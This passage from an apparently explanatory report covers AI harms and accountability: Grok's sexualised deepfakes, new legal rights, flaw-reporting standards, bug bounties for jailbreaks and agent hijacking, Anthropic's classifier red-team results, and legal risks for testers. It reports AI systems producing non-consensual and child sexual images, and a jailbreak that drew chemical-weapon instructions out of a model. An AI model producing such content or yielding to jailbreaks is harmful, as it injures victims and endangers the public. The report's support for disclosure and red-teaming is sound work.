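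The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children, or one every 41 seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. These estimates describe what the images appeared to show and do not establish that each one was illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the certainty of the estimate by giving 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. None of the counts include images that users made in private.

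X responded in stages within two weeks. It first admitted safeguard failures on 2 January, after Grok had produced images of two minors in underwear, according to Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok* (2026). Harrison Dupré reports that Musk early on laughed at the altered images and praised the growth in X's users. X first restricted the feature on 8 January, as The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports. On 14 January xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users, according to Muvija M of Reuters.

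City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* describes X's measures, which limit the editing of pictures of real people into revealing clothing, restrict image generation to paying subscribers, and block some functions in countries where the content is illegal. Restricting image generation to subscribers may make users easier to trace, but it does little to protect the people pictured. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the changes covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok Assistant on X, and that on the morning of 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear.

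Regulators also moved fast at first. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said on 7 January that it had contacted X and xAI after receiving complaints, so complaints had a visible effect in this case. Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, wrote to X on 5 January, gave it four days to reply and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether it should have submitted a special risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

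British law covered only part of the problem. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act applies to content that users share with each other or find through search. If someone makes an illegal image with the separate Grok app and keeps it to themselves, Ofcom cannot investigate xAI for creating it, but it can examine how X handled the risk if that person posts the image there. A separate criminal law, aimed at the person who types the request, closed some of the gap on 6 February by making it an offence to create such an image of an adult, or ask for one, without consent.

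Outsiders have kept finding failures since the January changes. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June *Wired* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, including some of an American elected official. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a September report by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Grok was still generating banned content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports, without giving a date, that Reuters journalists told Grok the people in their pictures had not consented, and it still produced sexualised images of them.

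Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision on Grok by early December 2026. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the regulator had narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding of a breach. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that some accounts without age checks could see pornography on X. X changed its systems, but Ofcom says this problem had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the Commission's case as still undecided.

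Victims have gone to court. Three teenagers in Tennessee are suing over abuse images, some of which abusers had made from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. Other plaintiffs allege that Grok created naked images from pictures of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, alleging that it had misled consumers about Grok's safety.

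American companies report suspected child exploitation to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Oregon alleges in its complaint that xAI sent the center more than 135,000 reports, of which fewer than 13,500 were usable at first because the others lacked basic details such as location. If that is right, a report about a victim could have reached the center and still been useless to the police.

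X denies being indifferent. In a statement on the day of the lawsuits, it blamed users who had deliberately broken its rules and said it had immediately strengthened Grok's protections. It said that software now checks each request before an image is made and each image afterwards, and that it reports offenders to the authorities. Virginia replies that people can still get round these controls and that its investigators saw Grok give users advice on how to do so. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

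The Dutch parents waited years for anyone to believe them. Grok's victims had public evidence and the support of researchers and regulators within two weeks, and they got a partial fix almost as quickly. But eleven months later there was still no ruling on who was responsible, and the product could still harm other people.

### Which rights are in force

Much of the law that would have helped in these cases is new, and some of it does not apply yet.

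| Right or duty | What it offers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | Information about solely automated decisions with serious effects, and a human review of many of them | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to the authority that supervises AI systems | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of AI's role in a decision | Depends on high-risk rules that start on 2 December 2027 |
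| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Complaints, court action and fines | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 16 and 22 | Notices of illegal content, with priority for trusted flaggers | In force since February 2024 |
| US Take It Down Act | Removal of intimate images within 48 hours | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 |
| Ofcom's 48-hour removal rule | The same deadline in British codes of practice | Proposed only |

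Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. They don't have to be a customer or have suffered harm. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its supervision, and the Article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. Data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, because they can go to court if the authority fails to report on progress within three months.

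Article 86 of the EU AI Act would have been useful to parents caught up in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It entitles people affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes public benefits and recruitment, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. They request the explanation from the organization that used the system, not its developer.

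The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 has its own starting date of August 2026, but it relies on the high-risk category, so anyone who invokes it before December 2027 is likely to face a dispute about whether it applies yet. The postponed rules include a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. Until that duty starts, some people affected by these systems will not know to ask about them.

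Data protection law fills part of the gap. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to her credit score, and that a formula would not be enough. This right applies only to fully automated decisions, so a government office can argue that an official made the final choice, as the Dutch benefits office could have done.

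The nudification ban, introduced by the Omnibus, applies to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the top fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. People can complain to national authorities or go straight to court, and the EU's AI Office has its own complaint tool for the systems it supervises. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, though one day is too soon to judge the law.

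Two other laws deal with copies already online. Under the Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, with or without an account. Platforms must deal first with notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations, such as child-protection hotlines, that a national regulator has approved for their expertise and independence from platforms. The platform still decides whether to remove the picture.

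The Take It Down Act gives the person in an intimate image, real or AI-generated, the right to have a platform remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must be signed, identify the image and state that the person did not consent. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, and the Act does not let victims sue a platform that ignores them. Civil liberties groups object that a short deadline without an appeal for the person who posted the image will lead platforms to delete lawful material, including journalism. This is a serious drawback, but a longer deadline would give people more time to copy the victim's image.

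Britain may adopt the same deadline. Ofcom (2026) is consulting until 20 January 2027 on codes that would require removal as soon as reasonably practicable, within 48 hours at most, and reporting routes that victims can easily find.

### Asking people before they complain

People can use any of these rights only after they have been harmed, and only if they know enough to object. A developer or public body can instead seek out the people its system might affect.

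Public testing events are one way to hear from these people. In late 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit, held a red-teaming challenge, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The organisers wanted to find cultural bias that English-speaking test teams would miss. They recruited 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries to work together in Singapore, and more than 300 other people took part online. The participants tested four language models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. They wrote in English and in their own languages, making everyday requests that might lead a model to produce a stereotype.

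Gender stereotypes formed the largest group of confirmed failures, at about a quarter. Prompts in regional languages accounted for well over half of all confirmed failures. That share is suggestive, but it is not a failure rate, and it depends partly on how much time people spent in each language. More worryingly, most failures took a single prompt, so an ordinary user could run into them without trying.

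The organisers hoped that developers would use the results to improve their models and that researchers would turn the results into repeatable tests. It is hard to tell whether the four models changed as a result, because none of the developers appears to have published a list of fixes traced to the event.

A standing panel can follow a system for longer. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on benefits, about Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city knew the history of the childcare scandal and took unusual care in other ways too: it left out nationality and tested for bias. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications in 2023. The city found that the model was now wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, and abandoned the project. MIT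 Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* reported this in 2025.

Amsterdam's officials had listened, by most standards, but they stopped the project because of the trial's results, not the council's objections. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "participation-washing" for the worst version of this, in which an organisation collects people's views, often without paying them, and cites the consultation as evidence that its system is fair. Selection adds to the problem, because people with time to sit on a panel may differ from those the system harms most. Someone whom a benefits office has accused of fraud, for example, has good reason not to volunteer for its advisory group.

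A body that wants to answer this objection has to give up some control. It can consult the panel while the project can still be cancelled, say in advance which findings would stop the project, and let the panel choose some of the tests. It can pay members and recruit them through organisations that affected people already trust. Afterwards it can publish each objection with its reply and let the same people test the system again. A city that does all this can still overrule its panel. Amsterdam might still have run its trial, but it would have had to explain publicly why it thought the people on benefits were wrong.

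## How does a researcher report a technical flaw, and what evidence is needed?

Unlike most people harmed by an AI decision, researchers can often run the system again, so developers expect more evidence from them: which model they tested, what they typed, how it responded and how often the flaw appeared.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard report for AI flaws. Its 34 authors included people from Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The last two companies run bug bounties, which are programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports. The group therefore knew a good deal about how companies sort reports, though some members had a business interest in more bounties.

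The paper makes three recommendations, all borrowed from software security. Researchers should submit standardised flaw reports. Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept these reports and can handle flaws shared by several companies' models. Developers should also promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers, a protection called a safe harbour. In their own summary of the paper, Longpre and Appel include the safe harbour among the developers' duties and give a different third recommendation, a central body that passes reports to everyone affected.

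### The fields of a flaw report

The table goes through the main fields, using an invented flaw in an invented model called Larkspur 2.

| Field | Why the developer needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | To ask questions; a pseudonym is enough | "Leaflet tester", with a forwarding address |
| System and version | To test the right model | Larkspur 2, version of 14 September 2026, through the programming interface |
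| Session | To find its own record of each run | 1,500 session numbers, attached |
| Time of the flaw | To compare with changes made to the system | 2–4 November 2026 |
| Context | To recreate the conditions | A new session each time, no earlier messages, no tools, default settings, requests sent from Portugal |
| Description | To understand what went wrong | When translating medicine leaflets into Portuguese, the model sometimes turns "every other day" into "every day" |
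| Steps to reproduce | To repeat the test | Ten leaflets and a script, attached; 150 translations of each leaflet |
| Frequency | To judge how common the flaw is | 3 wrong doses in 1,500 translations (0.2%) |
| Policy violated | To see why the behaviour counts as a flaw | The developer's published promise that translations keep doses unchanged |
| Tags | To decide who should act, and how fast | Possible physical injury; patients and carers; no attacker needed |

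The report's number, status and time of submission fill in automatically.

The policy field helps because developers often reject reports by saying the behaviour is expected. A researcher who can quote the developer's own promise has a good answer. Some harms break no written rule because nobody at the company thought of them, so *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw to include violations of an "explicit or implicit policy".

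That tool grew out of the 2025 proposal. In July, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced a working demonstration in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The tool begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has about 30. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

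During the form's design, researchers wanted fewer questions, while the people who receive reports wanted more detail. Existing forms also vary in length. Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields in the form run by MITRE, an American research organisation, and seven in OpenAI's security form. They found that only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first.

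Some evidence should never go into a report. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the image or sending it to the developer may be a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems in the same survey, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on this. The FLARE-AI tool does not accept such reports and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

Under the 2025 proposal, each developer would also publish rules of engagement setting out what testers may do, and the safe harbour would cover researchers who followed them. In ordinary security programmes, these rules usually require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid disrupting the service, give the company time to fix the flaw, and stop when they reach somebody else's data, since one stranger's address is enough to prove a leak. AI companies add their own conditions. OpenAI, for example, requires people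 who test how its agents connect to other companies' tools to follow those companies' terms as well.

### How many tries are enough?

The leaflet flaw occurs in about one translation in 500. If a failure has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.2%, an engineer who tries 50 times has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing a wrong dose. The engineer would need about 1,500 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

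The same difficulty arises in testing a repair. Suppose the developer changes the model and runs the script another 1,500 times without a single wrong dose. If the rate were still 0.2%, this would happen about 5% of the time. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is now below about 0.2%, the original rate. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 runs without a wrong dose.

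The before-and-after comparison is even weaker, because it rests on only three failures. If the repair made no difference, all three would still fall in the first 1,500 of the 3,000 runs one time in eight. The researcher's original figure is uncertain too, since three failures in 1,500 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.04% to 0.6%.

A researcher can make the flaw much easier to check by finding the conditions that trigger it most often. If the model fails in 10% of runs on a leaflet with several unusual doses, 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The report then has to give both this rate and the rate an ordinary patient would encounter, because the 10% applies only to the worst leaflet.

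The researcher needs to log every run, including the correct ones, because three screenshots of wrong doses could come from ten attempts or from ten thousand. If they tried 40 ways of wording the request and reported only the worst, the log should include the other 39. They should also explain how they decided that a run had failed, because a script that looks for one Portuguese phrase may miss a wrong dose worded differently.

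A small change in settings can change the failure rate. These settings include the system prompt, any tools the model could use, any memory carried over from earlier conversations, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Each run should start in a new session so that the runs are independent. Otherwise, one bad answer may make the next more likely.

The version matters most after the repair, when the developer needs to know whether a different result comes from a change in the system or from chance. A name like "Claude" is too vague, since it covers several model families, versions and modes. A dated version on the programming interface is best for measuring how often the flaw occurs, because it is less likely to change during the test. But the company may add instructions or filters in its app, so a careful researcher also tests for the flaw there. Exact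 times and session numbers let the company look up which version replied, if it has kept the records.

Collecting this much evidence requires automation, since 1,500 translations at one minute each would take a person 25 hours. A developer whose terms forbid automated collection of outputs therefore makes it very hard for researchers to supply the figures its engineers need.

Researchers and developers tried this standard of evidence at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024. Participants in a public test received documents describing what a model was for, and they had to support their reports statistically. An independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues say the event showed that structured testing by outsiders is feasible on a large scale. But few companies have a comparable panel, so a researcher whose evidence is rejected usually has no one to appeal to.

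To qualify for a reward in one of OpenAI's programmes, an attack in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least 50% of the time. This keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet someone who could send it to 30 people would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The rule also needs a minimum number of attempts to be reliable, because an attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in ten attempts about 38% of the time.

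Anthropic's published draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks grades severity differently, from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily an attacker could find the method. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, the grade is 0 regardless of the other scores. Staff can raise the calculated grade but not lower it.

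A report therefore has to show what an attacker could already do without the model. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would count for nothing today. On the same scale, a method that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero for ease of discovery, while one posted on social media gets the maximum, so the same jailbreak may receive a lower grade because its finder behaved responsibly. That is reasonable for deciding how urgent a repair is, but it would be a bad basis for deciding how much to pay the finder.

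### What the companies pay for

The four companies' programmes are much narrower than the 2025 proposal. The Google and Microsoft rows give terms that those companies published in 2025.

| Programme | What qualifies | What does not | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, ways round account bans | Jailbreaks, most harmful content | $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement |
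| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology test | Other subjects | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Technical faults, narrow jailbreaks | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help in Claude Fable 5 | Other subjects | None | Publication once both sides agree the timing |
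| Google AI bounty | Attacks that steal data or make a product take harmful actions | Jailbreaks, harmful content | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Publication after a fix |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Attacks that endanger other users or their data | Wrong or offensive answers, tricks that affect only the attacker | $30,000 | Publication after a fix |

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful questions. OpenAI and Anthropic pay the most for universal jailbreaks in biology, and both require researchers to apply first. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and made its temporary programme permanent. Both companies accept ordinary security reports separately. OpenAI raised the maximum reward for those to $100,000 in 2025, and Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* reports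 that Anthropic opened its security bounty to the public in May 2026.

The safety programme that OpenAI launched in March (OpenAI, 2026) came closest to accepting flaws that are not security problems. The company wanted reports of abuse and safety risks that would not count as vulnerabilities, and its safety and security teams can transfer reports between them. The reward is modest. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists a maximum of $7,500, for severe problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently and explain how to reduce.

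The leaflet flaw would fit poorly in all these programmes because it needs no attacker, exposes no data and involves no jailbreak. OpenAI might consider it, because the company makes case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific repair. But retraining a model to translate doses reliably may not count as a specific repair. A report that a hiring model ranks women lower would face the same problem. The programmes with the clearest rules and the largest rewards therefore exclude some of the flaws most likely to affect ordinary people.

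Companies take these reports through other channels. OpenAI has a "Report Content" form for outputs that break its policies. Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products. It also has a form for illegal content, but warns that completing it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Microsoft has feedback tools in Copilot. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes reports of problems with its models by email. These routes are easier to use than a bounty form, but they provide less room for evidence and usually no reward.

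Reports may also go unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a report about a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper sent to xAI's address in October 2025. It included redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. One case does not establish how xAI treats reports in general, but this report was about as serious as one can be. OpenAI and Anthropic set no deadline for replies in the published terms of their safety and biology bounties, so participants cannot easily tell when a delay has become a refusal.

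The secrecy terms are strictest for biology. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants need consent to publish their findings, but the company may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely. It alone decides what deserves payment. A researcher whose report the company rejects therefore cannot show anyone else the evidence to ask whether the decision was fair.

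Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already allows much of this in its cyber programme, where anyone can report without signing an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute that programme's different terms to outside pressure, since the American government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over a cyber jailbreak. The programme weakens the argument that companies must require permanent secrecy to receive reports of dangerous jailbreaks.

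### What Anthropic's safeguard tests found

Anthropic gave unusually full figures for the tests it publicised in early 2025. Its new safeguard used classifiers, separate AI models that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-month test in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all ten questions, but nobody found one.

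In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online and invited the public to try to jailbreak it. The Decoder reported that someone had passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak at that point. In its final results, Anthropic reported that four people had passed every level by the end of the test, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and that it paid $55,000 in total.

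Participants in the public test broke the safeguard, which those in the first test had failed to do. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the first version had refused too many harmless questions and Anthropic had revised it to make it more usable. Still, the results show why a bounty that finds no flaw is limited evidence that a safeguard works. It shows only that a particular group of people did not break one version in the time they had. Hours are also a crude measure of effort, since a beginner's hour counts as much as an expert's.

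The payments came to about $15 for each hour the public spent, and most participants received nothing. This is cheap for the company, but it may drive away specialists who could charge far more for the same work. It also gives someone with a promising but incomplete method little reason to share it. Anthropic now uses a sliding scale. It raised the maximum payment to $25,000 for a 2025 programme, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which invited earlier participants to attack an unreleased safeguard. It then raised the maximum to $35,000 for its permanent programme.

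### EchoLeak, from report to repair

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, took about five months to repair, even though it was reported under favorable conditions. The finders were professional security researchers, the effect was clearly a security matter, and Microsoft had staff whose job was to receive such reports.

Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found related security problems in May. Aim chose to wait until Microsoft had finished before publishing. On 11 June, Microsoft publicly listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, and Aim published its research. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything.

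Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and technology chief, told Fortune at the time that five months was very long for a problem of this kind. He thought it took that long partly because the flaw was new, so involving the right teams at Microsoft and explaining it to them took time. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already found that repairs to machine-learning systems often close only part of a security hole, as the first repair did here, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse.

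The dates also bear on how long researchers should wait before publishing. Many security researchers give a company 90 days. If Aim had published 90 days after its report, the details would have come out around April, near the time of the first repair and before Microsoft had found the remaining problems. Waiting longer protected Copilot's customers, but it also meant they used a product with a serious flaw for five months without knowing it, and they had only Microsoft's assurance that nobody had exploited it.

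### When too many reports arrive

Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute, want AI companies to copy this kind of arrangement for jailbreaks, with some preparation. The institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025) builds on the NCSC's existing guidance on software vulnerabilities and suggests good practice for bounty and disclosure programmes for people who find a way past an AI system's safeguards. It is also based partly on the institute's work as a judge in a public contest to break AI agents.

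The agencies support such bounties but, according to Professional Security, warned that companies might mishandle reports if they had not prepared for them. A company that opens a bounty before it can reproduce, grade and fix jailbreaks will collect dangerous information faster than it can act on it.

Even a well-run bug bounty programme can receive mostly reports that identify neither a vulnerability nor a bug. The small team that maintains curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, started a bounty in April 2019. By late 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which 15.4% were real vulnerabilities and another 19.4% were ordinary bugs. The team usually replied within an hour and took a median of 36 hours to decide whether a problem was a security matter. Few AI companies have published figures like these.

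The quality of reports to curl's bug bounty then collapsed. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, on daniel.haxx.se, that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 were real vulnerabilities. In July 2025 he had estimated that about 20% of submissions were "AI slop", long and plausible reports of problems that did not exist. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. At one real vulnerability in 20 reports, that is 30 to 240 hours of work per real vulnerability. The true average is probably towards the lower end, because the team could dismiss the worst reports in minutes, though convincing but false ones took far longer.

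Stenberg tried less drastic measures first. According to LWN, he added a question about whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. Curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. The bounty had worked well for years, leading to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities at a cost of just over $100,000.

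Ending the rewards carried a risk, because a few skilled people had done much of the useful work. Of the first 69 rewards, 25 went to one researcher, Harry Sintonen. Stenberg expected the best reporters to continue without payment. He rejected charging a fee to submit reports, partly because it would put off some people who had found real problems.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg wrote that curl had returned to HackerOne in March and that junk reports had almost disappeared. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Nearly all showed signs of AI use, but 15–16% or more described real vulnerabilities. He expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. People on many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

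The end of payments may explain the improvement, but so may better AI tools, and the two changes came close together. Money can't fully explain the earlier flood either, since Stenberg found that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no similar rise. The newer problem is in some ways harder because a team has to repair a real flaw rather than just discard a false report, and attackers with the same tools may find the flaw first.

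Large companies have more staff but can face the same problem. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that Google had temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software. That programme is separate from Google's AI bounty, and SecurityWeek did not establish that weak or machine-written submissions caused the pause.

Curl also offers a possible remedy. Stenberg had much less trouble with code that outsiders proposed, because some 200 automated checks tested it before anyone on the team had to look. Similarly, when a flaw report includes a script, an AI developer could run the script automatically in an isolated environment, as many times as the claimed failure rate requires. The leaflet report would be easy to check this way, and 1,500 translations would cost the developer little. A false report would fail the check without taking up an expert's time.

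Automatic checks would not work for every flaw. Software can compare a translated dose with the original, but it cannot reliably determine whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone make a weapon, or whether a model's advice was cruel to a grieving person. If companies used these checks to decide which reports people read, they would hear more about flaws that are easy to count. Companies would do better to use the checks to move confirmed reports to the front of the queue, and still have staff read a share of the rest.

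## What protects people who test AI systems without being invited?

The researcher who ran automated translations of medicine leaflets would have broken the rules of any developer that forbids automated use. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot produce hate speech, to test its safeguards, breaks most large developers' rules. The developer can close the researcher's account or sue. Depending on the test, a prosecutor might bring charges, and people whose private data turned up in the results might also sue. Several protections exist, but lawmakers and companies designed most of them for people who look for security holes.

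### Account bans

Account suspensions are the best documented of these risks. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies had good reasons.

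The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors, who showed that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney banned him without warning or explanation. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to warn that users who tried to violate copyright could face legal action.

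A ban can disrupt a researcher's other work, which may depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose tamer subjects as a result, such as text instead of images. Many test models they can download, such as Meta's Llama, since nobody can ban them from a model running on their own computer. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that some fear losing a chance to work at the company they test. These accounts come from informal discussions among researchers who had a grievance. But Longpre and colleagues also point out that they heard only from people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they may have missed the people the rules deterred most.

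### Computer-misuse law

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. It also lets companies sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a number-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper.

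A tester with a valid account can make a similar argument, but it is weaker after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Opening a new account after a ban therefore carries more legal risk than breaking the rules with the original account.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be designed to avoid harm, and the results must be used mainly to promote security or safety. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another user's messages to prove a leak fits this definition fairly well. One who shows that a hiring model ranks women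 lower may not, because the flaw isn't a security problem.

HackerOne, the bug bounty company, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing or state prosecutors from bringing charges under state law.

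### The 2024 request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 to limit piracy, forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright probably protects some of the software in an AI system, so researchers worried that getting past its safeguards might break this law. Companies can sue over violations, and wilful violations for profit can be crimes.

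Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with permission from the computer's owner or operator. People who test ChatGPT are using a service that runs on OpenAI's systems, often in ways OpenAI has not permitted.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption covering research into bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, OpenPolicy, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics that included Longpre supported him and asked the Office to also cover research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

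ACT (a trade association for app makers), two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group of copyright owners called Joint Creators opposed the exemption. They objected that it could cover almost any device with AI in it, including disc players, and that its supporters had not shown which access controls they needed to circumvent. They also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office cannot change.

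Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Office, largely agreed with this last argument. Her recommendation, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), called the research valuable but advised against the exemption because section 1201 did not appear to forbid the work the researchers had described. She examined each barrier they had named:

- **Accounts.** A password does control access. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban still enters a valid password, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
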